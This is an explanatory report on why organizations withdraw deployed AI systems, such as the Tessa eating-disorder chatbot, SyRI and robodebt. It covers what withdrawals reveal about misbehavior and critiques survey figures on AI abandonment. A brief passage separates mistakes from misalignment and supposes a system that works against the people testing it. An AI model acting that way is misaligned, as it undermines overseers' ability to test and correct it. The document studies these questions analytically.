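# When Organizations Abandon Deployed AI, and What Withdrawals Reveal About Detecting Misbehavior

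## What does it mean to abandon a deployed AI system?

In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American nonprofit, took down Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders, after a user showed that it had given her weight-loss tips. Someone had also complained about Tessa's answers in October 2022, but that time the chatbot stayed in service without the offending text, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

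An organization abandons an AI system when it stops building or using the system instead of fixing it. Researchers in information systems, the field that studies how people and organizations use computing, have written about such decisions since the early 1990s under the broader term "discontinuance", which also covers suspending or replacing a technology. If organizations abandon AI systems that behave badly, their withdrawals might help identify those systems. How well this works depends on the kind of withdrawal, the reason for it, and what had to happen before the organization could decide to withdraw.

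### Developers, deployers and subjects

Deployment means putting a system into operational use, so that its outputs reach real users or enter real decisions. The developer makes the system, the deployer puts it to use, and the subjects are the people its outputs affect. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act makes much the same distinction between developer and deployer. It defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system "under its authority", outside private life. It calls the developer a "provider", a term that also covers a firm that has someone else build a system and then markets it under its own name. Subjects may have no dealings with the developer or the deployer. For example, a job applicant is a subject if a program ranks her résumé, though she may never learn that the program exists.

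Several parties can also share one role. A university team built the first version of Tessa with the association's money, a company called Cass operated the chatbot and later altered it, and the association offered it to the public. People who read its diet tips could complain but could not switch the chatbot off.

### Five forms of discontinuance

*Toward a refined conceptualization of IS discontinuance* (Soliman and Rinta-Kahila, 2020) reviews 55 studies published between 1991 and 2017 and finds that researchers used "discontinuance" to mean five different things. It distinguishes them mainly by when each occurs in a system's life, which runs from exposure (people learn of the system) through adoption to continued use. Most of the AI examples in the table below appear in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), a study of 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms.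 The timing of Tessa's removal comes from *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023).

| Form | What the organization does | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Learns of a system and turns it down without using it | A Brooklyn landlord's plan for facial recognition, which the owner gave up after tenants organized against it |
| Regressive discontinuance | Stops soon after first use, before use becomes routine | Tessa as a stand-in for a human helpline, offline less than a week after the association announced the plan |
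| Quitting | Stops after a period of continued use, with no plan to return | Twitter's decision to drop the program that cropped users' images |
| Temporary discontinuance | Stops, but returns later or intends to | Moratoriums on selling or using facial recognition |
| Replacement | Stops using one system and does the same job with another | British exam boards' exchange of algorithm-assigned A-level grades for teachers' assessments |

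Real cases do not always fit a single row. Tessa had been answering users since at least October 2022, so its removal counts as quitting if use is dated from then, but the association's phrase "until further notice" left open a return. The US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. Soliman and Rinta-Kahila's test for whether a withdrawal is temporary is whether the user intends to return, and a ban imposed by a regulator doesn't show whether Rite Aid does.

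The scheme is more useful for its terms than as evidence about organizations. Only nine of the workplace studies in the review examined decisions made by organizations rather than by individual employees, and none of the work on temporary discontinuance did. Soliman and Rinta-Kahila also insist that using a system less is not discontinuance. By that definition, a company that halves its calls to a language model has not discontinued it, though this is easy to miss when the only data are usage figures.

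Rejection doesn't fit with the others, as they admit. The sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* shaped much of this research, defined discontinuance as "the decision to reject an innovation after having previously adopted it" (quoted in Vrain, Wilson and Andrews, 2022, *The discontinuance of low carbon digital products and services*). By that definition, turning down a system one has never used isn't discontinuance.

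Rogers had an older and simpler division, by motive. People abandon a technology either out of disenchantment, because its performance dissatisfies them, or to replace it with something better, as slide rule owners did when pocket calculators came along. In his account, disenchantment can arise because the tool doesn't suit the user, because a government agency has found it dangerous, or because the user has misused a tool that worked well. *Understanding Post-Adoption Behavior in the Context of Online Services* later applied the same division in a field survey of users of online services.

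For detecting misbehavior, why a system was abandoned matters more than when. An organization that rejects a system has never seen it run on the organization's own work, so it decides based on expectations or, at best, reports from elsewhere. An organization can replace a system that did everything its users wanted. When employees stop using a system temporarily, it is often because the system is unavailable or they lack support. Quitting seems more likely to reflect disenchantment, and the review includes firms that quit on ethical or legal grounds, but others quit because their strategy had changed or the system cost too much. Early disappointment is also ambiguous. One firm dropped an IT platform within months because its employees didn't understand how it would help.

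The remaining cases are those in which somebody stopped using a system because they disliked what it did. These are hard to identify from outside because disenchantment and replacement overlap. A bank that no longer trusts its model's answers will probably buy another model, and an observer sees only the switch. Studies of switching don't help much. Soliman and Rinta-Kahila report the criticism that such studies focus on the appeal of the new system and explain little about why the old one was abandoned.

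### Repairs, rollbacks, pilots and retirements

A repair changes a system, or the rules for its use, while keeping it in service. The October complaint about Tessa ended in a repair. A much larger repair involved a model that several hundred American hospitals had from Epic, a medical-records company, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After independent investigators found flaws in the model, Epic released a second version with completely different inputs and a different target, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. Johnson and colleagues class this as a repair because the automation stayed in place, though little of the original model can have survived.

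In a version rollback, the developer removes an update and restores the previous version. If Cass had removed Tessa's newest feature and returned to the older replies, the chatbot would have stayed online. A rollback can be a strong sign of misbehavior, perhaps stronger than many withdrawals, but a count of abandoned systems won't include it.

Canceling a pilot may only mean that the trial served its purpose. But the term "pilot" is used loosely. Oregon's Department of Human Services spent four years on what Johnson and colleagues describe as a pilot of a tool for predicting child maltreatment, and Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for over a year before the public heard of it. If a system's scores affect families and neighborhoods, the system is deployed as far as they are concerned, even if the organization calls it a pilot.

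A scheduled retirement is the least informative kind of ending. The developer switches off an old version on an announced date, usually because a newer one exists, and the deployer has to replace it without having chosen to.

The EU AI Act defines "withdrawal" as keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. It uses "recall" for getting a system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. Tessa's removal, a withdrawal in ordinary English, would be closer to a recall under the Act. The ordinary sense is the relevant one for studying misbehavior because it concerns systems already in use.

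### Does the reason belong in the definition?

Researchers disagree about what counts as abandoning an AI system. Johnson and colleagues define abandonment as a decision, by those with jurisdiction over a system, to stop developing, deploying or using it "due to its (potential) harms". In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) define it more broadly, as any organizational decision to stop building or using an AI system, at any stage and for any reason, including money. They use a separate term, non-development, for decisions not to build a proposed system at all. They argue that the harm-based definition treats abandonment as a reaction that comes mostly after deployment, and so leaves out projects that ended for lack of resources.

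Each definition suits the study it came from, but using the harm-based one to ask whether withdrawals reveal misbehavior assumes part of the answer. Cases picked because critics alleged harm can't show what share of all withdrawals harm explains. The wider definition doesn't presuppose harm, but it includes many systems that no outsider ever used. It is probably sensible to accept any reason for abandonment, as Chappidi and Singh do, and to look only at deployed systems.

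Two smaller differences affect any count of abandoned systems. The first is whether replacing a system counts. Johnson and colleagues describe abandonment as doing away with a type of automation altogether, so a police force that swaps one predictive program for another has not abandoned anything. Chappidi and Singh's wording would include the swap, because the force has stopped using a system. The second is what counts as one system. Dozens of American police departments used PredPol, a predictive-policing product, and Johnson and colleagues enter it as one abandoned system if at least one department gave it up. That is a reasonable convention for studying campaigns, but a product can be listed as abandoned while it is still in daily use somewhere else.

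### Failures, misbehavior and misalignment

A visible failure is one that people can recognize when they encounter it, without special tests. A subtle failure looks like acceptable output and is discovered only through aggregate data, an audit or later events. VioGén, a program of Spain's interior ministry, estimates the risk that a perpetrator of gender violence will attack again, and it underestimated that risk in some cases. In one woman's file, a mistakenly low score looks the same as a correct one. An independent nonprofit interviewed women by telephone to find out how the assessments had gone.

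Whether a failure is noticed also depends on who sees it. Sharon Maxwell, the user whose screenshots led to Tessa's withdrawal, had struggled with an eating disorder for years and worked as a consultant in the field. When the chatbot recommended a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories, she recognized the danger at once, but said the same advice might sound benign to a general listener.

Misbehavior is conduct by an AI system that its developer or deployer did not want, whatever the cause. Misalignment is the narrower case in which the system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. The two need different remedies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes mistakes from misalignment because a mistake involves no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can greatly reduce the risk. A system that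 works against the people testing it is harder to fix.

Tessa is a borderline case. It began as a program that could only choose among prewritten replies, and Cass later added a feature that composed new answers with generative AI. The association's chief executive said she would never have approved the change, so the diet advice was clearly misbehavior from the deployer's point of view. It is less clear whether it was misalignment. The feature may simply have given a person who asked about healthy eating the stock answer that would suit most people who ask, which would make it a mistake about the audience. One could also argue that the association intended a tool that never encourages weight loss and that the new feature served some other purpose, which is what misalignment means. The first reading seems better, since there is no sign that anything in the system worked against correction.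 The association gave a third explanation, which would make the episode misuse: *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, published by TheWrap, reported that it blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot.

A deployer can withdraw a system without establishing what caused its behavior. The withdrawal may therefore be decent evidence of misbehavior without being evidence of its cause.

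### From failure to decision

A withdrawal over a failure comes at the end of a chain. A failure occurs. It leaves a trace, such as a log entry, a screenshot or a smaller benefit payment. Somebody notices the trace, and somebody attributes it to the system. The finding reaches a person with authority over the system, and that person decides to stop using it. (A withdrawal over cost or strategy skips the chain entirely, which is why the motive has to come first.)

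Johnson and colleagues describe a similar path in six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death, where "death" covers what happens after the organization gives up the system. Their path starts with discovery because they studied campaigns, which can only begin after someone has found a failure. Judging what withdrawals can reveal requires starting two steps earlier, with the failure itself and the trace it may leave.

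Every link has to hold, so the chances multiply. Let *t* be the probability that a failure leaves a usable trace, *n* that someone then notices it, *a* that someone attributes it to the system, *r* that the finding reaches a person with authority, and *d* that this person decides on withdrawal. Each is conditional on the links before it, and

P(withdrawal | failure) = *t* × *n* × *a* × *r* × *d*

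Suppose, for illustration, that each link holds 80 percent of the time. The product is about 0.33, so about two in three failures end without a withdrawal, even though no single link looks weak. The detection rate, meaning the share of failures that someone notices and attributes to the system, is the product of the first three terms, or about 0.51.

A system may stay in service because nothing went wrong. It may also stay because the failure left no evidence, or because people took the output for normal or blamed a clerk or a careless user. A complaint may have got no further than a help desk. Or the person in charge may have heard about the failure but preferred a repair, thought the system's benefits outweighed its faults, or felt unable to give it up because of what it had cost or what a change would cost. In Arkansas, a program cut the hours of home care that Medicaid, the public health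 insurance for people on low incomes, would pay for. One beneficiary wrote to ask the state to turn it off and return to human assessment. People had noticed the failure and attributed it to the program, but officials resisted, and the program ran until a state court invalidated it three years later.

Repeated failures make withdrawal more likely, up to a point. With the same invented figures, ten failures would give a 98 percent chance of at least one withdrawal, provided that each passes through the chain independently. Often they don't. If nobody keeps records, or if complaints go to an office with no power over the system, the thousandth failure will be lost at the same step as the first.

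## How often do organizations abandon AI, and what do the figures measure?

Nobody keeps a count of AI withdrawals, which makes it harder to study how failures lead to them. In the United States, the closest thing to an official count is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Since September 2023, the bureau has asked firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. The answers show how many firms use AI at a given time. Press reports have used them to infer how many firms have stopped, which the survey doesn't measure.

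### The 2025 dip at large firms

AI use at big companies seemed to fall in the summer of 2025. Lichtenberg (2025), in *'Human skills' are at a premium again*, reported that use at firms with more than 250 employees had dropped from a peak of 14 percent to 12 percent. Holmes, in *Census Bureau Says Corporate AI Adoption is Slowing*, reported a larger drop, from roughly 15 percent in June to around 11 percent by the end of August. Lichtenberg used a six-survey average, which probably explains most of the difference. Lichtenberg's headline described companies as "backpedaling on error-prone AI", but the Census Bureau had not asked companies whether errors were the reason for the decline.

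The dip is small enough that it could be sampling error. The bureau splits its sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and asks each panel once every 12 weeks, so consecutive readings come from different firms. Few of the responses come from large firms. According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note (Allen, 2026), firms with 250 or more employees made up 2.2 percent of roughly 20,000 responses per survey in late 2025, or about 440 firms. If the numbers were similar that summer, sampling error alone adds about three percentage points either side of a single reading of 14 percent, and a bit over one point either side of a six-survey average. Holmes's four-point fall is therefore hard to tell from noise. A two-point fall between averages is about the largest that chance would be likely to produce, and starting the comparison from the peak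 makes a chance fall more likely.

Lichtenberg also made the reversal look sharper than it was by saying that AI use at large firms had earlier climbed steeply from 3.7 percent in September 2023. That was the rate for firms of all sizes. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) put the largest firms at 7.2 percent in the survey's first months. Allen found that use across all firms grew by 68 percent (3.9 percentage points) in the year to September 2025, despite a slowdown in the second quarter.

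### Why the old and new series can't be joined

In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking firms about their use of AI in any business function. It had previously asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks like drafting emails. Under the new wording, about 18 percent of firms reported using AI at the end of 2025. The share had reached 19.8 percent by early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It was 21.7 percent in July, according to a WeWork analysis of the bureau's data reported in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking* (2026).

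Large firms' reported AI use fell to 12 percent in the summer of 2025 in the old series and was 37 percent by the following spring in the new one. Much of that jump comes from the change in the question's wording. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) cites a comparison in which the old question produced a figure of 7 percent and the new one 17 percent.

Rescaling the old figures wouldn't work either, because the jump varied so much by sector. Allen found that it ranged from 47 percent in professional services to 159 percent in manufacturing, presumably because a manufacturer that used AI only in its marketing department could truthfully answer no before the change. The jump also includes some real growth during the autumn, which nobody can separate from the totals.

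The break would also distort any attempt to track organizations that stop using AI. Suppose a factory dropped an AI scheduling system in October 2025 but kept a chatbot for its sales staff. It would have changed from a user to a non-user under the old wording, then counted as a user again in November under the new wording, without adopting anything new.

### Net change and gross exits

Even an unbroken series would give only the net change:

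users next period = users now + entrants − leavers

Say that 20 firms in 100 use AI now and 22 do six months later. If 3 of the original 20 gave it up, 5 others must have started. Adoption rose by two points and yet 15 percent of the users left. The same rise fits very different histories:

| Users now | Entrants | Leavers | Users next period | Share of users who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 0% |
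| 20 | 5 | 3 | 22 | 15% |
| 20 | 12 | 10 | 22 | 50% |

We can learn slightly more from a falling total, because it means more firms stopped using AI than started. If the same 100 large firms had answered before and after the 2025 dip, the number using AI would have fallen from 14 to 12, so at least 2 must have stopped. But it's also possible that 6 stopped and 4 others started.

Counting the firms that stop using AI requires following the same firms over time. The Census Bureau could do this, because it sends each firm its questionnaire four or five times in a year, but its published summaries don't include the rate at which firms stop. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) presents the bureau's latest AI supplement, a longer set of questions that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. Its summary results cover current use, expected use and the business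 functions involved.

The closest substitute is two years older and measures firms' expectations. In the surveys of 2023 and 2024, Bonney and colleagues found that 67.9 percent of firms using AI expected to be using it in the next six months, 14.5 percent expected to stop, and 17.6 percent didn't know. Of all firms, 0.7 percent were users who expected to stop and 2.8 percent were non-users who expected to start. If these expectations held, the number of firms using AI would grow even though about one user in seven stopped. The firms that expected to stop were smaller, averaging 22 employees compared with 34 for all users.

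The 14.5 percent figure is not a reliable exit rate, because some of those firms may have kept using AI and some of the undecided may have stopped. Allen notes that firms' plans at the start of 2025 matched actual adoption by the end of June. That match suggests the plans were a good guide to total adoption, but it doesn't show that individual firms followed their plans, because unexpected exits and unexpected entries can cancel out.

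Following the same firms over time would also introduce errors. Only about 10 percent of businesses responded during the latest supplement, and a firm that responds twice may have a different person fill out the form each time. When the Census Bureau tested its AI questions, some respondents worked in accounting and didn't know their company's technical plans. If an IT manager reports AI use in March and a bookkeeper who doesn't know about it reports none in June, the data will wrongly show that the firm abandoned AI.

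Account records avoid this problem because a vendor can see when a customer leaves. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied organizations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's paid workplace product, between January 2024 and March 2026. Their total use, measured in output tokens (the word fragments a model generates), grew about sevenfold from June 2025 to March 2026. Among organizations that had adopted the product by June 2025, use grew nearly fourfold.

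The paper's main findings also include no exit rate. Organizations stay in the data only while their workspace is active, and the analysis of who uses the product six months after adoption includes only organizations still active then. Fourfold growth in use by a fixed group of customers is compatible with heavy losses. If a fifth of them left and the rest used the product five times as much, total use would still quadruple. The whole team worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors, and they limited one of their samples to protect commercially sensitive information, so it's not surprising that they didn't publish a figure for lost customers. Such a figure would also mix abandonment with replacement, since a customer who leaves ChatGPT may be moving to a rival.

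### S&P Global's 42 percent

The best-known industry survey figure on AI abandonment covers neither deployed systems nor 2025, the year it is cited for. It comes from S&P Global, a financial-data company that sells its research by subscription, and is that 42 percent of companies abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17 percent the year before.

Johnston (2025) published the number in *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes* on January 13, 2025, too early for it to describe that year. It comes from a survey of 1,006 mid-level and senior professionals in North America and Europe, conducted between October 21 and November 25, 2024. The 17 percent comes from a similar survey in late 2023. According to S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), the question was what percentage of AI projects in proof of concept (a small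 trial of whether an idea works) "are abandoned before production". The average answer was 46 percent, and 42 percent of companies were scrapping most of their trials.

Articles that repeated the figure dropped both details. Lazzaro (2025), in *‘AI fatigue’ is settling in as companies’ proofs of concept increasingly fail*, wrote that the share had reached 42 percent "so far this year", possibly because the survey has "2025" in its title. CIO Dive (2025) gave the 42 percent figure without the words "before they reach production".

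Those words decide what the figure can be used for. A system that has reached production can't count towards it, so the 42 percent doesn't include a single withdrawal like Tessa's. S&P Global calls the share of scrapped trials a "failure rate", but a company that tries ten ideas to find five worth keeping has arguably run its trials well. The 42 percent is also a jumpy measure, because a company that goes from scrapping 48 percent of its trials to scrapping 52 percent crosses the line. (The MIT finding that 95 percent of generative AI pilots at large companies were failing, which Lichtenberg mentions alongside the Census dip, is about pilots too.)

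S&P Global has since run the survey again. In *Agentic AI Use Cases*, a podcast on the new results, Hanselman and Johnston (2026) discuss a "clogged project pipeline" in which many initiatives remain in limited deployment. The public summary has no new abandonment figure, and only subscribers can see the full data.

### Sinch's 74 percent

Another popular figure does concern deployed systems. In May 2026 Sinch, a cloud communications company, reported that 74 percent of enterprises had shut down or rolled back an AI agent that communicates with customers. Sinch commissioned the survey, and an independent panel company recruited the respondents. Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026) describes them as 2,527 decision-makers at organizations with at least 1,000 employees, in ten countries and six industries, who answered in January 2026. Sinch excluded organizations that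 were neither using nor planning to use AI in customer communications.

For *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), Sinch asked respondents whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". About 31 percent answered yes because of leaked personal or other data, 21 percent because of hallucination (confident false statements) or risk to the brand, 17 percent because they couldn't audit what the agent had done, and 6 percent for some other governance reason. Sinch calculated the 74 percent only among organizations that had already put an agent into production. Headlines such as *New Sinch Data Reveals 74% of Enterprises Have Rolled Back AI Agents* (Carey, 2026) omit that condition.

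The 74 percent would include both a company that reverted one of its twenty agents for an afternoon in 2024 and a company that shut down its only agent for good. The first is a repair rather than an abandonment, and repairs probably make up most of that figure. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), the North American edition, describes engineers diagnosing and rebuilding an agent after a rollback. Sinch also expects nine in ten organizations to have a live agent by the end of 2026, which would be impossible if most of the 74 percent had given up on agents.

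Among organizations that described their guardrails (the controls on what an agent may do) as fully mature, the rate was even higher, at 81 percent. Sinch thinks these organizations monitor their agents better and catch failures that others miss, which would mean that some organizations reported no rollback because they weren't looking for failures. This may be right, but there are other possible explanations. Sinch asked about any past rollback, so organizations that have run more agents for longer have had more chances to roll one back. Sinch reports that in financial services, the organizations with the most mature guardrails were also the furthest along in deployment. Some organizations may also have built their guardrails in response to a rollback.

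### One firm, many systems

The surveys also differ in what they count as one case. Castellacci points out that a firm may have many AI applications at once, each combining a technology, a business function and a purpose, so firm-level measures average over very different systems. He proposes counting applications instead.

The same events can produce an abandonment rate of 0, 9 or 100 percent, depending on the measure. Suppose 100 firms each use 11 AI applications, and over a year every firm drops one because of a governance failure and keeps the other ten. The Census Bureau would find no exits, since all 100 firms still use AI. A count of applications would show that the firms had abandoned 100 out of 1,100, or 9 percent. All 100 firms would answer yes to Sinch's question.

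Firms with only one AI application do show up in the Census data when they drop it. Such firms may not be rare, since *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57 percent of AI-using firms use it in three or fewer business functions. An exit rate for firms would therefore mostly reflect light users, while a large bank could retire dozens of models without counting as an exit. According to Allen, 95 percent of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but firms with 250 or more employ over half of the workforce. When a large employer withdraws a system, the change can affect far more people than the firm's weight in the survey suggests.

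Incident collections such as the AIAAIC repository list individual systems, but they don't give the total number of deployed systems, which is needed to calculate an abandonment rate.

### Failure as a cause

The surveys are weakest on how many withdrawals happened because something went wrong, which is the figure that matters for detecting misbehavior. In its 2023 and 2024 supplement, the Census Bureau asked every firm that didn't expect to use AI in the next six months for its reasons, including whether AI had failed to meet expectations. But only about one in a hundred of those firms was using AI at the time, so the most common answer, that AI didn't apply to the business, came mainly from firms that had no AI to abandon.

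S&P Global's respondents named confidence in accuracy and budget limits as their most common challenges, at 29 percent each, but they were describing their AI initiatives in general, not the ones they had scrapped. In one of the few direct statements about causes, a fifth of respondents said that a shortage of cybersecurity skills, which has little to do with how an AI system behaves, had led to a canceled or failed project.

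Sinch asked whether organizations had shut down an agent because of a governance failure. A manager who shut one down because it cost too much had to answer no, so the survey can't show what share of all shutdowns resulted from failure. Some governance failures also aren't misbehavior by the AI. Sinch treats data leaks as infrastructure failures and hallucinations as model failures. By that classification, about a fifth of the organizations with a deployed agent had pulled one back because of the model's output or the risk to their brand.

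The figures suggest that failures have not driven firms out of AI faster than new users have adopted it, at least over any long stretch since 2023. Executives at large companies also often report having pulled back an agent at least once after something went wrong, so companies sometimes notice failures in deployed systems and act on them.

Even a perfect count of withdrawals caused by failure wouldn't show how often failures lead to withdrawal, because the count equals the number of failures multiplied by the probability that a failure leads to withdrawal. Ten withdrawals could mean that people caught and acted on 10 of 12 failures, or on only 10 of 1,000.

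## Which failures lead organizations to withdraw a system?

Nobody knows how often failures end in withdrawal, but several researchers have collected cases of withdrawn AI systems and recorded what went wrong beforehand. The largest collection comes from Chappidi and Singh, who searched the AIAAIC repository in October 2025, when it had 2,109 entries. In 143 of them, the column on the organization's response contained a word such as "suspension", "scrapped" or "withdrawal". They removed 52 of these because no AI system was involved, or because the organization had only updated the system or had since brought it back. That left 91 abandoned systems, 77 of which had been deployed.

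### Ethical concerns and poor performance

The table below shows the recorded reasons for withdrawal. Most systems had more than one. The paper's text and its summary table disagree on four of the six categories, so the table below includes both counts. Where this section gives a single figure, it uses the one from the text, which provides more detail. The last column comes from a small survey of practitioners.

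| Reason | Public cases, text (of 91) | Public cases, summary table (of 91) | Practitioners' cases (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | 48 | 45 | 6 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 38 | 37 | 1 |
| Development problems, including poor performance | 26 | 23 | 11 |
| Resource constraints | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Organizational dynamics | 3 | 10 | 8 |

Ethical concerns dominate the public cases whichever counts one uses. Of the 81 systems that raised them, 41 involved bias or discrimination and 41 involved privacy or security. Only 23 of the 91, about a quarter, involved a model that performed badly in a pilot or in use. ("Stakeholder feedback" covers public backlash, expert criticism and investigative reporting, so it describes how an objection arrived more than what the system had done.)

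The categories behind these figures overlap, so the figures don't show that organizations withdraw AI for being unethical far more often than for malfunctioning. A facial recognition program that misidentifies women of color more often than white men is both biased and inaccurate. Tessa's diet tips could count as unsafe advice, which is an ethical concern in this scheme, or as poor performance.

The bigger problem with using withdrawals to detect misbehavior is that many of the withdrawn systems probably did what their deployers wanted. Tenants who object to facial recognition at their front door because they don't want their landlord to watch them would have the same objection if the program never made a mistake. Johnson and colleagues point out that a more effective surveillance technology could still violate civil rights. A withdrawal prompted by such objections shows that people rejected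 the system's purpose, but it provides little evidence about whether the system behaved as intended.

Malfunction plays a larger part in *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study by the Data Justice Lab, a British research group. It lists 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, canceled or banned. In 31 cases, the government itself doubted whether the system did what it was designed to do. Criticism or protest from civil society figured in 26 cases, critical media investigations in 24, legal action in 19, and governments' own concerns about privacy, fairness or bias in 13. These counts overlap too, and with the smaller categories they add up to 147 reasons, or about 2.4 per system.

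Only 31 of the 61 systems had gone into regular use. Another 18 of the 61 cases were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, that the researchers classed as pre-emptive. Nine of the 19 "legal actions" were city councils passing bans, which leaves about ten lawsuits and formal complaints. Of the 31 systems in use, 17 had drawn critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge.

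Effectiveness probably ranks higher in Redden and colleagues' study partly because of where the cases came from. AIAAIC collects controversies, so an agency that quietly drops a useless program is unlikely to appear in it. Redden and colleagues also asked experts in several countries which systems they knew of, and read government documents. In one of their cases, the German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside reviewers to evaluate PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was trying out, and decided against it partly because of what the reviewers found.

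### Withdrawals that never reach the news

Chappidi and Singh ran their survey to find cases that had never made the news. They recruited people who commission, build or monitor AI systems, and had 28 usable responses describing 12 abandoned systems. The reasons were almost the reverse of those in the public cases. Development problems figured in 11 of the 12 and ethical concerns in three. (An appendix gives different reasons for one of the 12, which would shift four of the counts by one.)

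One team tried to build its own language model to compete with the industry's. It had too little data, training took too many resources, the model wasn't good enough, and buying an existing tool was easier. Another team wanted to identify high-risk labor operations but couldn't measure what it was trying to predict. Journalists presumably didn't write about these failures because such failures rarely hurt anyone outside the organization.

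The paper's summary of the survey covers 17 systems, but organizations never abandoned five of them. They kept developing these five even though respondents thought they should have stopped. In one case, a respondent warned a client that a tool for extracting details from leases might hallucinate, but the client still wanted AI.

Twelve cases from the researchers' professional networks can't establish how common any reason is. They also provide little evidence about deployed systems, since most ended during development. Respondents recorded only one as ending at deployment, a chatbot for people applying to public assistance programs. Its team worried about misinformation and about people relying on it too much, but the project also had changing priorities, no clear measure of success and low uptake in the pilot. An outsider who knew only that the project had ended couldn't have told which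 of these problems mattered most.

Governments also end AI projects for reasons unconnected with harm. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports that Britain's technology department closed some internal AI pilots in May 2026 so it could replace outdated systems faster. A closure like this would not belong in an incident repository.

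### Why consumer products fell faster

The 40 campaigns in Johnson and colleagues' study were all public, but they ended differently. In 24 of them somebody abandoned the system, at least in one place, and in the other 16 it was still in use when they wrote. By comparing quick cases with slow ones, they arrived at seven factors that seemed to matter:

- whether the people affected use the system themselves or are subjects who may not know about it
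- what its owner says it is for
- how many other processes depend on it
- whether the owner gave public notice of it
- whether outsiders can test it
- how visible the criticism is
- whether regulators and lawmakers are willing to act

Organizations withdrew consumer products faster than systems they used on people who were unaware of them. A chatbot user knows that a program wrote the answer, can ask again, and can post a screenshot, while someone whose home care hours are cut sees a decision by an agency and may not know that a program made it. Users of consumer products are therefore more likely to notice a failure, and much more likely to attribute it to the system.

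Outsiders can also test a public chatbot themselves, which they can't do with a program that runs only inside a welfare office. To estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect 1,200 patients in Missouri, legal aid organizations and researchers had to enlist home care nurses to fill out assessments.

This is probably not the whole explanation, because consumer products are also easier to withdraw. A chatbot usually stands alone, so its owner can switch it off quickly. A program that allocates care is part of a bureaucracy, and when courts struck such programs down, officials rushed to train human assessors. Johnson and colleagues list both factors, but 40 hand-picked cases are too few to separate their effects.

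Tessa fell very quickly once the criticism was public. Before that it had survived at least one complaint, and probably two. The National Eating Disorders Association released it in February 2022. The complaint of October 2022 came from the head of another eating disorder organization, who objected to its advice on "healthy" snacks. Early in 2023, Cass's chief executive told Michigan Public, the association reported an unsuitable answer from the new generative feature and Cass dealt with it right away. (The association's chief executive said she didn't know which incident he meant.)

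News broke on May 24, 2023, that the association was closing its helpline. Five days later, Sharon Maxwell posted about her exchange with Tessa. The association called her claims a lie, then deleted the comment after she sent screenshots, according to Fortune (2023). Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, reproduced the problem and posted her screenshots. The association took Tessa down on May 30, less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's evidence.

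The association repaired Tessa after the private complaints and withdrew it after the public one. The advice reported publicly was also worse, since telling someone with an eating disorder to cut 1,000 calories a day is more harmful than recommending fruit. A second person had confirmed the fault, and the association was already being criticized over its helpline. But the October complaint also came from someone who worked in the field and knew exactly what was wrong, so a lack of expertise can't explain why Tessa stayed in use after it. Johnson and colleagues saw the same pattern in other cases, where owners were less likely to fix the problem or abandon the system when they dealt with a critic privately.

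### Why court cases took years

Owners chose to give up most of the abandoned systems in Johnson and colleagues' study. When a court or regulator forced the decision, it took much longer, often several years. This must be partly a selection effect, since an owner who gives in after a week of bad press never gets to court. Plaintiffs also had to find out how a system worked, often from an agency that couldn't explain it, and then show that it broke a law written without algorithms in mind. In Idaho, lawyers for people on Medicaid spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to secure a settlement.

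A system can keep running after its failures are largely known. Australia's "robodebt" program, which wrongly accused thousands of people of receiving too much in benefits, lasted nearly four years. Redden and colleagues note that it continued despite government reviews, press coverage and legal challenges, and that people had to prove their innocence.

Johnson and colleagues argue that passing a new ban is far quicker than fighting a case under existing law. That may be true of the vote itself, but Redden and colleagues found that years of campaigning preceded the city bans in their collection, so the difference is probably smaller when that time is counted.

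The best-known European case is SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a Dutch government system dating from 2014 for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Civil society groups and two private individuals sued the state, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. On February 5, 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

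The Hague District Court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the law didn't strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy, because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The court didn't base its decision on a finding that SyRI had flagged innocent people, so we can't infer from the withdrawal how many errors the system made.

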